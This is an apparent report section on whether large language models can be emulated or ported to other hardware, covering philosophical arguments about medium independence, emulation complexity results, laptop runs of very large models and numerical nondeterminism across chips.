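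Being enbrained doesn't make a system harder to emulate in principle. One of Shiller's examples is a Bitcoin-mining chip with separate circuits for each part of the SHA-256 calculation, which any laptop can also do, only more slowly. Shiller is mainly interested in whether physical continuity matters to a mind's identity. If it does, a copy of an enbrained AI might count as a different individual, but it could still do whatever the original did.

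Living neurons are a harder case. Philosophers call a system "medium independent" if it doesn't matter what it is made of, as long as the material can support the right structure. A chess game, for example, is the same game with wooden pieces or on a screen. Chirimuuta argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (in the same 2026 volume of *Philosophy of AI* as Shiller's paper) that this test is too easy to pass. She calls a system practically medium independent only if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people can implement in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources.

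She argues that no description of the brain is likely to meet both conditions. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the chemical signals between and within neurons, which affect how animals learn. A description of every molecule might capture everything the brain does, but simulating even one neural circuit at that level would take too much computation.

Chirimuuta thinks the chemistry matters because brains evolved under pressure to economise. An arm used as a digital signal, either raised or lowered, carries one bit. If its exact angle also counts, it carries more information, but the code becomes harder to transfer to a flag or a candle. A computer is easy to copy because most properties of its material don't affect what it computes, but keeping those properties from interfering takes energy. Chirimuuta argues that brains could not waste energy this way. She cites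 an estimate that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, over 100,000 times as much.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson replies to Chirimuuta that computation is by definition the implementation of a formal system, so it is medium independent even in neurons. Chirimuuta responds that neuroscientists haven't shown that brains implement a formal system, and that even if they do, an equivalent that needed a data centre the size of Asia would be useless. Gualtiero Piccinini and Neal Anderson point to artificial networks that model parts of the brain as evidence that the material matters less. Chirimuuta considers these models too incomplete to settle the question, though she acknowledges that one highly simplified model of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well.

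The dispute is about what can be emulated in practice. Evolutionary pressure to save energy gives some reason to expect that fine chemical details affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how many of them a good copy would need. Chirimuuta says researchers still need to estimate how much computing power a chemically detailed simulation would take. If she is right, an AI made of living neurons might be impossible to move to silicon. She doesn't rule out digital systems with an "alien" intelligence of their own, and she counts the functions of existing digital computers as practically medium independent. In a footnote she suggests today's deep learning models may be an exception, because only specialised hardware can feasibly run them. But GPUs and laptop processors are both made of silicon, so by her definition moving a model from one to the other doesn't change the medium.

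### Does software have any behaviour of its own?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to discussing software apart from the hardware that runs it. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and different hardware could turn the same string of bits into different actions. Bennett calls the belief in a software mind separate from its hardware "computational dualism", comparing it to René Descartes's belief in a mind separate from the body. He writes the program as f1, the interpreter as f2 and the surrounding world as f3. What happens in the world is then f3(f2(f1)), so a claim about f1 alone is incomplete.

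Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that favours the simplest explanations of what it has observed. How simple an explanation is depends on which universal machine runs it. Researchers first thought AIXI set an upper limit on intelligence, but Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that its optimality depends on the choice of machine. Bennett concludes that theories of software superintelligence have the same fault, and that "immortal" computations don't exist because software is only a configuration of hardware. His follow-up, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), describes hardware as an "abstraction layer" between software and its environment.

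Bennett is right that a program's behaviour depends on its interpreter, but an emulator supplies the interpreter too. If the program f1 was written for one processor, a second processor can run it through an emulator of the first. The second processor and the emulator together do the job of the interpreter, f2, so f2(f1) stays the same. The software can be a physical configuration in both machines, just as two copies of a book are separate physical objects with the same words. Bennett also assumes that every computational system people can build is finite. A finite system that follows fixed rules is Turing-emulable, so his account gives no reason to think an AI would be tied to one machine.

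His point about the environment, f3, still matters for systems that act in the world. A copy needs access to the same tools, and it also has to respond in time. A slow computer that emulates a robot's controller will work out the right movements, but the robot may fall over before it receives them.

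## How much time and memory does emulation cost?

An emulator needs more steps than the machine it emulates. In theory, the extra steps are manageable on ordinary computers, and an emulator with almost unlimited time could run with surprisingly little working memory. In practice, a large language model is slow on a small machine mostly because reading the weights takes so long. One laptop has run a model with 2.78 trillion weights at about one token every three seconds.

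### Emulating one machine on another

Turing's universal machine writes out configurations that can get longer during a run, because a run of T steps can fill up to T squares of tape. As the configurations get longer, each emulated step takes more work than the last.

Later designs lose much less time. Theorists usually study Turing machines with several tapes, each with its own head. A one-tape machine can emulate these by keeping the contents of all the tapes on its single tape, but its head may have to cross the whole written area for each step. Emulating T steps therefore takes on the order of T² steps, meaning at most some fixed number times T². The computer scientist Fred Hennie proved that for some tasks no one-tape machine can avoid this squaring.

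In 1966 Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that a universal machine with two tapes needs only on the order of T log T moves to emulate T steps, where log T is roughly how many times one can halve T before reaching 1. Their machine keeps in one fixed place the squares that the emulated heads are scanning, and shifts everything else past them. It divides the contents into zones that double in size with distance and leaves some free space in each, so most steps disturb only the nearest zones. The machine rearranges a zone of about 1,000 squares about once every 1,000 steps, and with the second tape as scratch space, each rearrangement takes a small multiple of 1,000 moves. Each zone therefore adds about the same number of moves per step on average, and a run of T steps needs about log T zones. For a trillion steps, log T is about 40, so the emulation takes some multiple of 40 trillion moves,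 whereas squaring the number of steps would give a trillion trillion.

Real computers can jump straight to any address in memory, so they avoid even the factor of 40. An emulator for an old games console, for example, reads one of the console's instructions, looks up what it does, and updates a stored copy of the console's memory. If this takes 20 instructions on a processor of the same speed, an hour of the original run takes 20 hours to emulate, however long the program is. A programmer can avoid most of this slowdown by writing a port in the new machine's own instructions, as EXO Labs did for its Pentium II and as developers do when they put large models on laptops.

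### One processor instead of many

AI companies run large models on many processors at once. A single processor can do the same work by carrying out the first step of each processor, then the second step of each, and so on. If p processors each take t steps, the single processor needs about p × t steps. A job that keeps 10,000 processors busy for a minute would take one such processor about a week. It would also need enough memory for the working data of all 10,000.

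The loss is often smaller than this, because processors in a large group spend part of their time waiting for data from each other or from memory. A single processor can also spend time waiting for memory. In a test of a laptop engine, going from one processor thread (a stream of instructions that can run alongside others) to four cut the time per token from 0.45 to 0.20 seconds. Using twelve or more threads only cut it to 0.18 seconds, because the memory couldn't deliver weights any faster.

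### The extended Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis is about what a machine can compute, however long it takes. The extended Church–Turing thesis adds the claim that a Turing machine with a supply of random bits can simulate any physically realistic computer with at most a polynomial slowdown, so T steps become at most some fixed power of T, such as T² or T³. For a run of 100 steps, T³ is a million, while the exponential 2^T is about a million trillion trillion. Simulating directly addressable memory on tapes, or many processors on one, causes only a polynomial slowdown.

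Quantum computers are the likely exception. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that splits large numbers into their prime factors in a polynomial number of steps. The fastest known methods for ordinary computers take a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. If large quantum computers work as physicists expect, and no fast ordinary method exists, which nobody has proved, then the extended thesis is false. The original thesis would still hold, because an ordinary computer can emulate a quantum one slowly.

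Today's AI systems run on ordinary chips, so the exception doesn't affect them. But the extended thesis doesn't determine whether a copy on a particular machine would be fast enough to use. Running a program a million times slower is consistent with the thesis, yet at that speed a one-second reply would take over 11 days.

### Saving memory by spending time

A machine that runs for t steps can visit at most about t squares on each tape, so an emulator needs at most order t working memory. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this to order t/log t. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that order √(t log t) is enough for any Turing machine with several tapes, a much lower bound than many theorists had thought possible. Ignoring constant factors, emulating a run of a trillion steps takes about 6 million squares instead of up to a trillion.

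The method works backwards from the end of the run:

1. Divide the run into blocks of b steps. In one block, each head can reach only a short stretch of its tape.
2. To redo a block, the emulator needs the machine's state at that point and the stretches of tape that the block uses. It can get these from a few earlier blocks.
3. Start with the last block, list the blocks it depends on, then list the blocks those depend on, and continue back to the start. This produces a tree with up to about t/b levels.
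4. Work out the result at the top of the tree from the results below it.

For the last step, Williams used an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz had already found for trees of this kind. It adds new values to numbers already in memory and later subtracts them, so every level can use the same b symbols of space. Each of the t/b levels also needs its own space of order log b. The total is of order b + (t/b) × log b, and Williams chose b to make the two parts about equal, which gives √(t log t). The obvious method, which goes down one branch at a time and keeps a result of about b symbols at each level, would need about t symbols and save no memory.

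The algorithm saves space by repeatedly discarding results and recomputing them. The same block can appear in the tree an enormous number of times, and Williams notes that for blocks of b steps, a key part of the Cook–Mertz calculation takes time exponential in b. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of the whole simulation, for a run of t steps, as 2 to a power of order √(t log t). For a trillion steps and a constant of 1, that is a number with almost 2 million digits. The algorithm is "not likely to have practical applications", according to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025).

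Williams extended the theorem to computers with directly addressable memory, but only for programs whose memory addresses at each step can be calculated in advance. A neural network that uses all its weights for every token meets this condition, because it reads them in the same order whatever the text is. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proved a version that fits such a network more directly. It shows that a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, can be evaluated in working space of order √(s log s), where s is the number of gates. For other programs the known savings are smaller. Henzinger and colleagues report that a manuscript from OpenAI reduces the space for a program of t steps to roughly t^(4/5), or about 4 billion for a trillion steps.

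None of these results makes the weights smaller. Theorists count only working space, and they assume that the machine can read its input at any time without storing it there. For a language model, that input includes the weights. Kimi K3, a very large model, needs about 0.21 gigabytes of working space for the stored keys and values of a 4,000-token text, while its weights take up 982 gigabytes even when compressed. Williams's method could shrink only the 0.21 gigabytes, and it would have to reread the weights every time it repeated a calculation.

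### A ceiling on speed

A processor can store very little data on the chip itself. For each token, it has to fetch the weights that the model uses, multiply by them, and discard them to make room for more. The number of bytes a second that a machine can move from storage to its processor is its memory bandwidth. If a token needs 10 gigabytes of weights and the machine moves 100 gigabytes a second, the token takes at least a tenth of a second. In general:

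tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The blog post *I Got 18 tok/s From a 27B Model on a MacBook* (vinoth12940, 2026) applies this to a model with 27 billion weights, stored in about four bits each. The model uses every weight for each token, so the laptop has to read about 17 gigabytes per token. With a bandwidth of 120 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most 7 tokens a second, which was also its speed before any optimisation. The match may be partly luck, because Apple lists a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second for the laptop's M4 Pro chip, which would raise the limit to 16 tokens a second. An Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, with a bandwidth of 936 gigabytes a second, could reach 55.

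Doing the arithmetic for each token takes far less time than reading the model's weights. At two operations per weight, the model needs 54 billion operations per token. A computer that did 10 trillion operations a second would finish them in about 5 milliseconds, but reading the weights at 120 gigabytes a second would take over 140 milliseconds.

The formula gives an upper limit, and real speeds can be much lower. "Memory" in the formula means wherever the weights are stored. If they don't all fit in a laptop's main memory, the processor has to read the rest from the drive, which is typically many times slower.

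### Kimi K3 on a laptop

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.78 trillion weights, and the files take up 1.42 terabytes, or 22 times the memory of a 64-gigabyte laptop. In nearly every layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router picks 16 of 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, the model uses 104 billion weights per token, less than 4 per cent of the total.

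The company SQLite Cloud wrote an engine called WASTE that takes advantage of this. Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine* describes running the whole model on a 64-gigabyte MacBook Pro. The developers first compressed the experts from about four bits per weight to three, which reduced the files to 982 gigabytes but made the model somewhat less accurate. The engine keeps the weights that every token needs, about 27 gigabytes, in the laptop's main memory. It leaves the experts on the built-in drive and reads about 17 gigabytes of them per token, as the router picks them.

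The drive can read 12.78 gigabytes a second in the pattern that the engine uses, so reading 17 gigabytes takes 1.33 seconds and the maximum speed is 0.75 tokens a second. In a discussion on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the developers reported measuring 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second, less than half the maximum. The laptop took 49 seconds to produce 16 tokens in answer to a question about the capital of Italy.

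The developers also measured where the time went. At 0.33 tokens a second, each token took about 3 seconds. Reading experts from the drive took 53.5 per cent of that, or about 1.6 seconds. Multiplying by the experts took another 20 per cent, and attention took most of the rest. If the engine had done all its calculations while the next weights were arriving, each token could have taken little more than 1.6 seconds. Much of the gap therefore came from reading and calculating one after the other.

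A later version of the engine supports this explanation. By August 2026 the developers had renamed it and raised its speed on the same laptop to between 0.45 and 0.62 tokens a second. According to SQLite Cloud's *WARP* (2026), the new version reads experts while it calculates. It also predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them early. The router still chooses the experts, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't change the output. SQLite Cloud now puts the experts for one token at 18.3 gigabytes, which lowers the ceiling to 0.70 tokens a second. The fastest runs came close to that, although the true ceiling is somewhat higher when some experts are still in memory from the previous token.

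Developers can easily overestimate speeds like these before they have a working program. Bambini writes that tests on a smaller model had led the team to expect between 1 and 1.5 tokens a second from Kimi K3. The team had underestimated how long the calculations would take and how much memory the shared weights would use, which left less room to keep recently used experts.

Giving WARP more of the laptop's memory slowed it down. It generated 0.63 tokens a second with 17 gigabytes set aside for recently used experts, but less than 0.1 with 29 gigabytes. More of the experts it needed were then listed as being in memory, but the operating system had run short of memory and had often moved them out to the drive. Bambini also reports that using the laptop's graphics processor was 22 per cent slower than using the main processor.

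Using fewer experts per token makes the model faster. When the developers cut the number from 16 to 8, the speed rose from 0.59 to 0.89 tokens a second. Halving the number of experts didn't double the speed, because the shared part of the model takes the same time either way. With 4 experts the speed was 1.06 tokens a second, but the model stopped following the prompt after a few tokens.

All the WASTE and WARP speeds come from the engine's own developers and from one laptop. Results from a separate engine, *Strata*, give some idea of how much speed depends on the machine. Its developer ran Kimi K3 on a workstation with three graphics cards and about four times the laptop's memory, and each token took 38.6 seconds. Even this workstation could hold less than a quarter of the experts in memory, so it also had to read them from storage. Strata uses at least four bits per weight, so each token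 needs about 23 gigabytes of experts. If nearly all the time went on reading, the storage delivered only about 0.6 gigabytes a second. Ordinary computers can easily have storage this slow. An external USB drive that SQLite Cloud's developers tried with the laptop delivered 0.94 gigabytes a second, so reading 17 gigabytes from it would take 18 seconds.

Models run much more slowly on the same workstation once they no longer fit in its memory. A preview version of DeepSeek V4, which takes up 167 gigabytes, ran at about 4 tokens a second. GLM-5.2 takes up 388 gigabytes, more than the main memory and graphics cards can hold together, and ran at 0.283 tokens a second. That is about 14 times slower for a model a little over twice the size.

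### Smaller models and older machines

In March 2026, a few months before the Kimi K3 runs, the developer Dan Woods used the same approach for Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights that normally uses about 17 billion of them per token. Willison (2026) reports in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* that Woods gave an AI coding assistant an Apple research paper on running models from a drive and had it run 90 experiments. The resulting program ran the model on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory and generated more than 5.5 tokens a second with the experts stored at two bits per weight. Woods then found that the two-bit version could no longer use tools properly, so he switched to four bits. The four-bit version took up 209 gigabytes on the drive and generated 4.36 tokens a second.

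Some of that speed came from changing the model. Qwen3.5-397B normally uses 10 experts at a time, and Woods reduced this to 4. Willison found the evidence on quality weak, so the figures are better evidence for running something close to the model on a laptop at a usable speed than for running the model as released. Six days after that post, Willison (2026) passed on reports of Qwen3.5-397B running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second, and of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, running on a 128-gigabyte laptop at about 1.7 tokens a second.

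Much older hardware can run only tiny models at a comfortable speed. On its Pentium II, EXO Labs measured 39.31 tokens a second for the model with 260,000 weights and 1.03 for one with 15 million. For a model with a billion weights, it extrapolated a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token. That model doesn't fit in the PC's 128 megabytes of memory, so EXO Labs timed a piece that did fit, timed the drive separately, and combined the results.

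The three figures follow the same pattern as those for the newer machines. Going from 260,000 to 15 million weights makes the model 58 times larger and 38 times slower. Going from 15 million to a billion weights makes it 67 times larger but 111 times slower, because most of the weights must now be read from the drive.

### Reading the weights less often

A machine can beat the simple ceiling if it uses each weight for more than one token before discarding it. One way is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in a single pass through its weights and keeps those that match its own predictions. If it keeps two guesses and adds one token of its own, it produces three tokens from one reading of the weights. vinoth12940 combined this method with other software changes to raise the 27-billion-weight model's speed from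 7 to 18.3 tokens a second.

Speculative decoding works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because different tokens need different experts, so checking several tokens at once means reading several sets of experts. In a variant of Woods's program, *flash moe*, this extra reading cancelled out the gain.

A model can also process many prompt tokens together, because the full prompt is available from the start. SQLite Cloud's developers measured 2.35 times fewer reads for a group of 16 prompt tokens than for the same tokens processed one at a time. Reading a prompt was still slow. The first version of the engine processed about 0.47 tokens a second, so the laptop would have needed about six hours to read a 10,000-token document before producing any output. In the later version, an image 896 pixels square counts as 256 tokens and takes about 12 minutes to process, at about 2.8 seconds per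 token.

Data centres gain much more from sharing each reading of a weight, because they serve many users at once, while someone running a single copy on a laptop has no other users to share it with. Data centres also keep the weights in fast memory attached to the graphics processors, with the model spread over several of them. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports 50 tokens a second for each user and 1,622 for each graphics processor in tests run in August 2026. Each processor was therefore doing enough work for about 32 users, and one reading of a weight could serve several of them.

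### How long would it take?

The table turns these speeds into waiting times for a 500-token reply and for a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words of English.

| Model and machine | Tokens per second | 500 tokens | A million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 in a data centre | 50 | 10 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Qwen3.5-397B on a 48 GB laptop | 4.36 | 2 minutes | 2.7 days |
| Kimi K3 on a 64 GB laptop, August 2026 | 0.6 | 14 minutes | 19 days |
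| Kimi K3 on the same laptop, July 2026 | 0.33 | 25 minutes | 35 days |
| Kimi K3 on the Strata workstation | 0.026 | 5.4 hours | 1.2 years |
| A billion-weight model on a Pentium II (extrapolated) | 0.0093 | 15 hours | 3.4 years |

The speed needed depends on the task. At 0.33 tokens a second, Kimi K3 would be too slow for conversation or for reacting to events as they happen, but it could still write a short report overnight. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens would take the laptop more than eight hours. An AI agent can easily use a million tokens on a large task, so a job that took it a morning in the data centre would take over a month on the laptop.

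More laptops would help with some tasks but not others. A hundred of them, each running its own copy at 0.33 tokens a second, could together write a million tokens in about eight and a half hours. That would be useful for a hundred separate jobs, but it wouldn't speed up one long chain of reasoning, because each token depends on those before it. To speed that up, the laptops would have to split one copy of the model between them, each keeping its share of the weights in memory instead of reading them from its drive. They would then need to pass intermediate results over a network for every token.

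These speeds also reflect the software and hardware of 2026, and the hardware needed for a given level of ability has been falling.

### Training costs far more than running

Training a large model takes far more computation than using it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 4. A computer that did 10 trillion (10^13) operations a second would need about 1.6 million years for this. Generating a million tokens with Kimi K3 takes two operations per token for each of 104 billion weights. The same computer could do that arithmetic in about six hours, provided that the weights reached its processor quickly enough.

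The difference arises mainly because developers train a large model on trillions of tokens. Each token also takes about three times as many operations in training as when the model is running, because the training program has to compute both the model's prediction and how to change the weights. Training needs more memory too, since it usually stores several extra numbers for every weight.

Companies can finish training in months because the work divides well between processors. The text already exists, so thousands of processors can work on different parts of it at once and then combine their changes to the weights. If 100,000 chips each did 10^15 operations a second without waiting, they would finish 5 × 10^26 operations in about two months.

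Someone who copies the weights does not have to repeat the training. If they had only the code and the training data, they would have to train the model again, which no laptop could finish.

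## Does a model behave the same on different hardware?

A language model usually computes slightly different numbers on different chips, and these differences often change the text of a long reply. The model normally performs tasks about equally well on each chip, unless developers make mistakes when moving it or compress its weights too far.

### Three standards of sameness

"The same behaviour" can mean at least three things:

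- **Same bits:** given the same input, both machines produce exactly the same pattern of 0s and 1s at every step.
- **Same probabilities:** given the same text, the two machines' probabilities for the next token differ by less than a chosen tolerance.
- **Same competence:** both machines do equally well on tasks such as solving maths problems, even if they word their answers differently.

An emulator can reproduce a model's output bit for bit on different hardware, but it takes extra time. Programmers who port a model usually match only its output probabilities so that it runs faster. A copy with compressed weights may give different probabilities but perform tasks equally well, and some copies perform worse.

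An auditor who wants to prove what a company ran on its servers has good reason to ask for bit-for-bit identical results, but someone who steals a model to write software only needs it to do that competently.

### Why chips get different sums

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the nearest numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. A processor that adds 1 to 100,000,000 therefore has to round the result back to 100,000,000, and the order of a sum can change the answer:

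(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each result in a large matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum among many small processors and then combines their subtotals. The fastest way to arrange this work depends on the chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest arrangement on three Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The search returned the same arrangement on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes.

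The circuits that multiply matrices also differ. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), tests on Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 showed that they keep 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively while adding up products. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a sum of four products for which this kind of difference matters:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 gives 0.0020, but an L40S gives 0.

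### From rounding to different text

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text, because the most probable token is usually much more probable than the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose one chip gives "Queens" a probability of 0.41 and "New" a probability of 0.40, while another chip's rounding changes these to 0.397 and 0.413. A program that always picks the most probable token will write "Queens" on the first chip and "New" on the second. The chosen word then becomes part of the model's input, so the two machines continue different texts from then on.

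Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At about 1 per cent of positions, the most probable token was at most 11 per cent more probable than the second. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, switching chips typically changed the ratio of their probabilities by about 6.5 per cent, as in the example above. On these figures, roughly one token in 200 to 500 should change. Even at one in 500, a 1,000-token answer has about an 86 per cent chance of changing somewhere. In the tests, at least one pair of chips produced different text for between 31 and 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and problem set.

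When the researchers used an existing method that does the arithmetic in 32 bits, at most 0.51 per cent of problems diverged. More precision makes changes proportionally rarer but never rules them out. The inputs also have to match. One model's standard prompt includes the date, so test runs that continued past midnight diverged for a reason unrelated to the chips.

### Different answers from the same server

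A model can give different answers to the same prompt even on one type of chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. Although the program always picked the most probable token, it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

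Changes in batch size are the main reason a model computes different results from the same input. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are, so a user's reply depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's processors finish their work, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is rarely the cause, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical bits each time.

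The server is still Turing-emulable, because the other users' requests are part of its input. An emulator that receives all the requests in the same batches can reproduce every reply. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports one exception. Some code for compressed weights adds subtotals in whatever order they arrive, so an exact replay would need a record of that order.

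Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that they add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new versions made the server slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-weight model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output could cut a server's total speed by 56 per cent, because every request in the batch had to use the slower code. *CoRun* (2026) reduces this slowdown by padding batches to controlled sizes, so the server can keep using its faster code. It processed 15 to 324 per cent more than the earlier method in the same time.

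A company that uses none of these methods can't count on its own servers to produce bit-for-bit identical output when a user repeats a question. Requiring a copy elsewhere to match the original bit for bit would therefore hold the copy to a stricter standard than the original meets.

### Getting the same bits on another machine

Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the calculations of four Nvidia chips. It copies three things:

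1. How the chip's matrix circuits add. They line up a group of products with the largest one, cut off any bits that don't fit, and add what is left as whole numbers.
2. The chip's shortcuts for functions such as exponentials, which can differ slightly from the correctly rounded answer. Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible input.
3. The order in which the software combines subtotals, which depends on the size of the matrices.

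In tests on blocks of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the emulator matched almost every intermediate result exactly, including all 71 million numbers from one part of the model on an A100. It also matched the A100 through the whole model on two short texts. The one failure involved an undocumented Nvidia routine that the H100 sometimes uses for short texts. Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much computation as the plain arithmetic.

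The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other companies' chips. Cankaya expects both to be possible, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* provides software models of the matrix circuits in several AMD chips.

A model can be moved between chips with the same matrix circuits without an emulator. Cankaya found that two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did the H100 and the newer H200, but an A100 and an H100 gave different results. These differences are regular enough to identify the hardware.

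Programmers can also write code that adds in the same order on every chip. Cooper and colleagues did this for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. Across twelve combinations of model and problem set, only one problem produced different text on different chips. The code avoids the chips' fastest matrix circuits, which round differently. The researchers tested it only on Nvidia chips.

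### Different text, similar ability

A model can produce different text on different hardware and still answer equally well. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares runs of a model with 1.7 billion weights on two Nvidia chips. The tokens differed in about 58 per cent of the replies, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point, and all nine of the study's rechecked conclusions stayed the same. This comparison covered only one small model and two chips of the same generation.

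*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a larger effect from varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues, it found that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so that is about three of them. Choosing differently between two nearly tied tokens should help about as often as it hurts, so I expect most such gaps to shrink on a longer test.

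### Claude on three families of chips

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company aims to give users the same quality of response on all of them, which is the competence standard. Three faults kept it from doing so in August and early September 2025, and two of them affected only TPUs.

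One TPU fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the reply. Some replies contained obvious errors in code. The fault affected three Claude models, and Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The other TPU fault involved two bugs. Claude computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the second bug. A fast, approximate method of finding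 the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

The remaining fault, which was unrelated to the type of chip, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic gave no comparable figures for the TPU faults.

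User complaints led Anthropic to discover all three bugs. Its tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the reports were confusing because symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, and it said it would continuously test quality on the servers that handle users' requests.

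A port can therefore be faulty for weeks before its developers notice. But these were software faults that Anthropic could fix, and Claude kept running on all three families of chips. Someone running a stolen copy would have fewer users to report such problems.

### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has no built-in support for. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) explains how engineers converted R1 and a related model, V3, to 8-bit whole numbers, which the chip can multiply quickly.

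The main difficulty was that the numbers passing between layers varied over a range 10 to 100 times wider than the weights did. Whole numbers are evenly spaced, so stretching the scale to fit a few very large values makes the small ones hard to distinguish. The engineers shifted some of this range to the weights by shrinking the numbers and enlarging the weights by the same factor. For example, 50 × 0.02 becomes 5 × 0.2, which still equals 1, but 5 is easier to fit on a short scale.

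*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares a version of R1 converted in this way with DeepSeek's own service and published results, and finds "largely comparable" accuracy across a range of standard tests. The team was testing its own system, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Changing the number format ruled out bit-identical results without emulation, but the conversion seems to have preserved most of the model's competence.

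Later DeepSeek models needed less adaptation after release. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that DeepSeek had already adapted V4 to Huawei's chips when it released a preview in April 2026. Porting continued after that. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips for six of its low-level code libraries. Other developers can use these libraries instead of writing their own.

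Training has been harder to move to different hardware than inference, but someone with a copy of the weights doesn't have to repeat it. Huawei said that its chips did some of DeepSeek V4's training, but *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training after succeeding with inference. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei chips as the main hardware for training V5 in 2027.

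### How faithful was Kimi K3 on a laptop?

Developers ran Kimi K3 on a laptop, at well under one token a second, and checked their engine against a reference program written with PyTorch, a standard AI toolkit. They reported in the discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model that the final scores for each token matched to within 0.0000036. They also said the engine computes the same scores on Mac, Linux and Windows computers.

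However, they put the weight error from compressing the experts to three bits at 19.4 per cent. If they used the usual definition, the typical change in a weight was about a fifth of a typical weight's size. They estimated that using four bits would reduce the error only to 15.2 per cent and increase the data the laptop must read per token by a third.

The close match shows that the engine does the right arithmetic with the weights it receives. Those weights still differ from the ones Moonshot AI released, and the weight error measures by how much.

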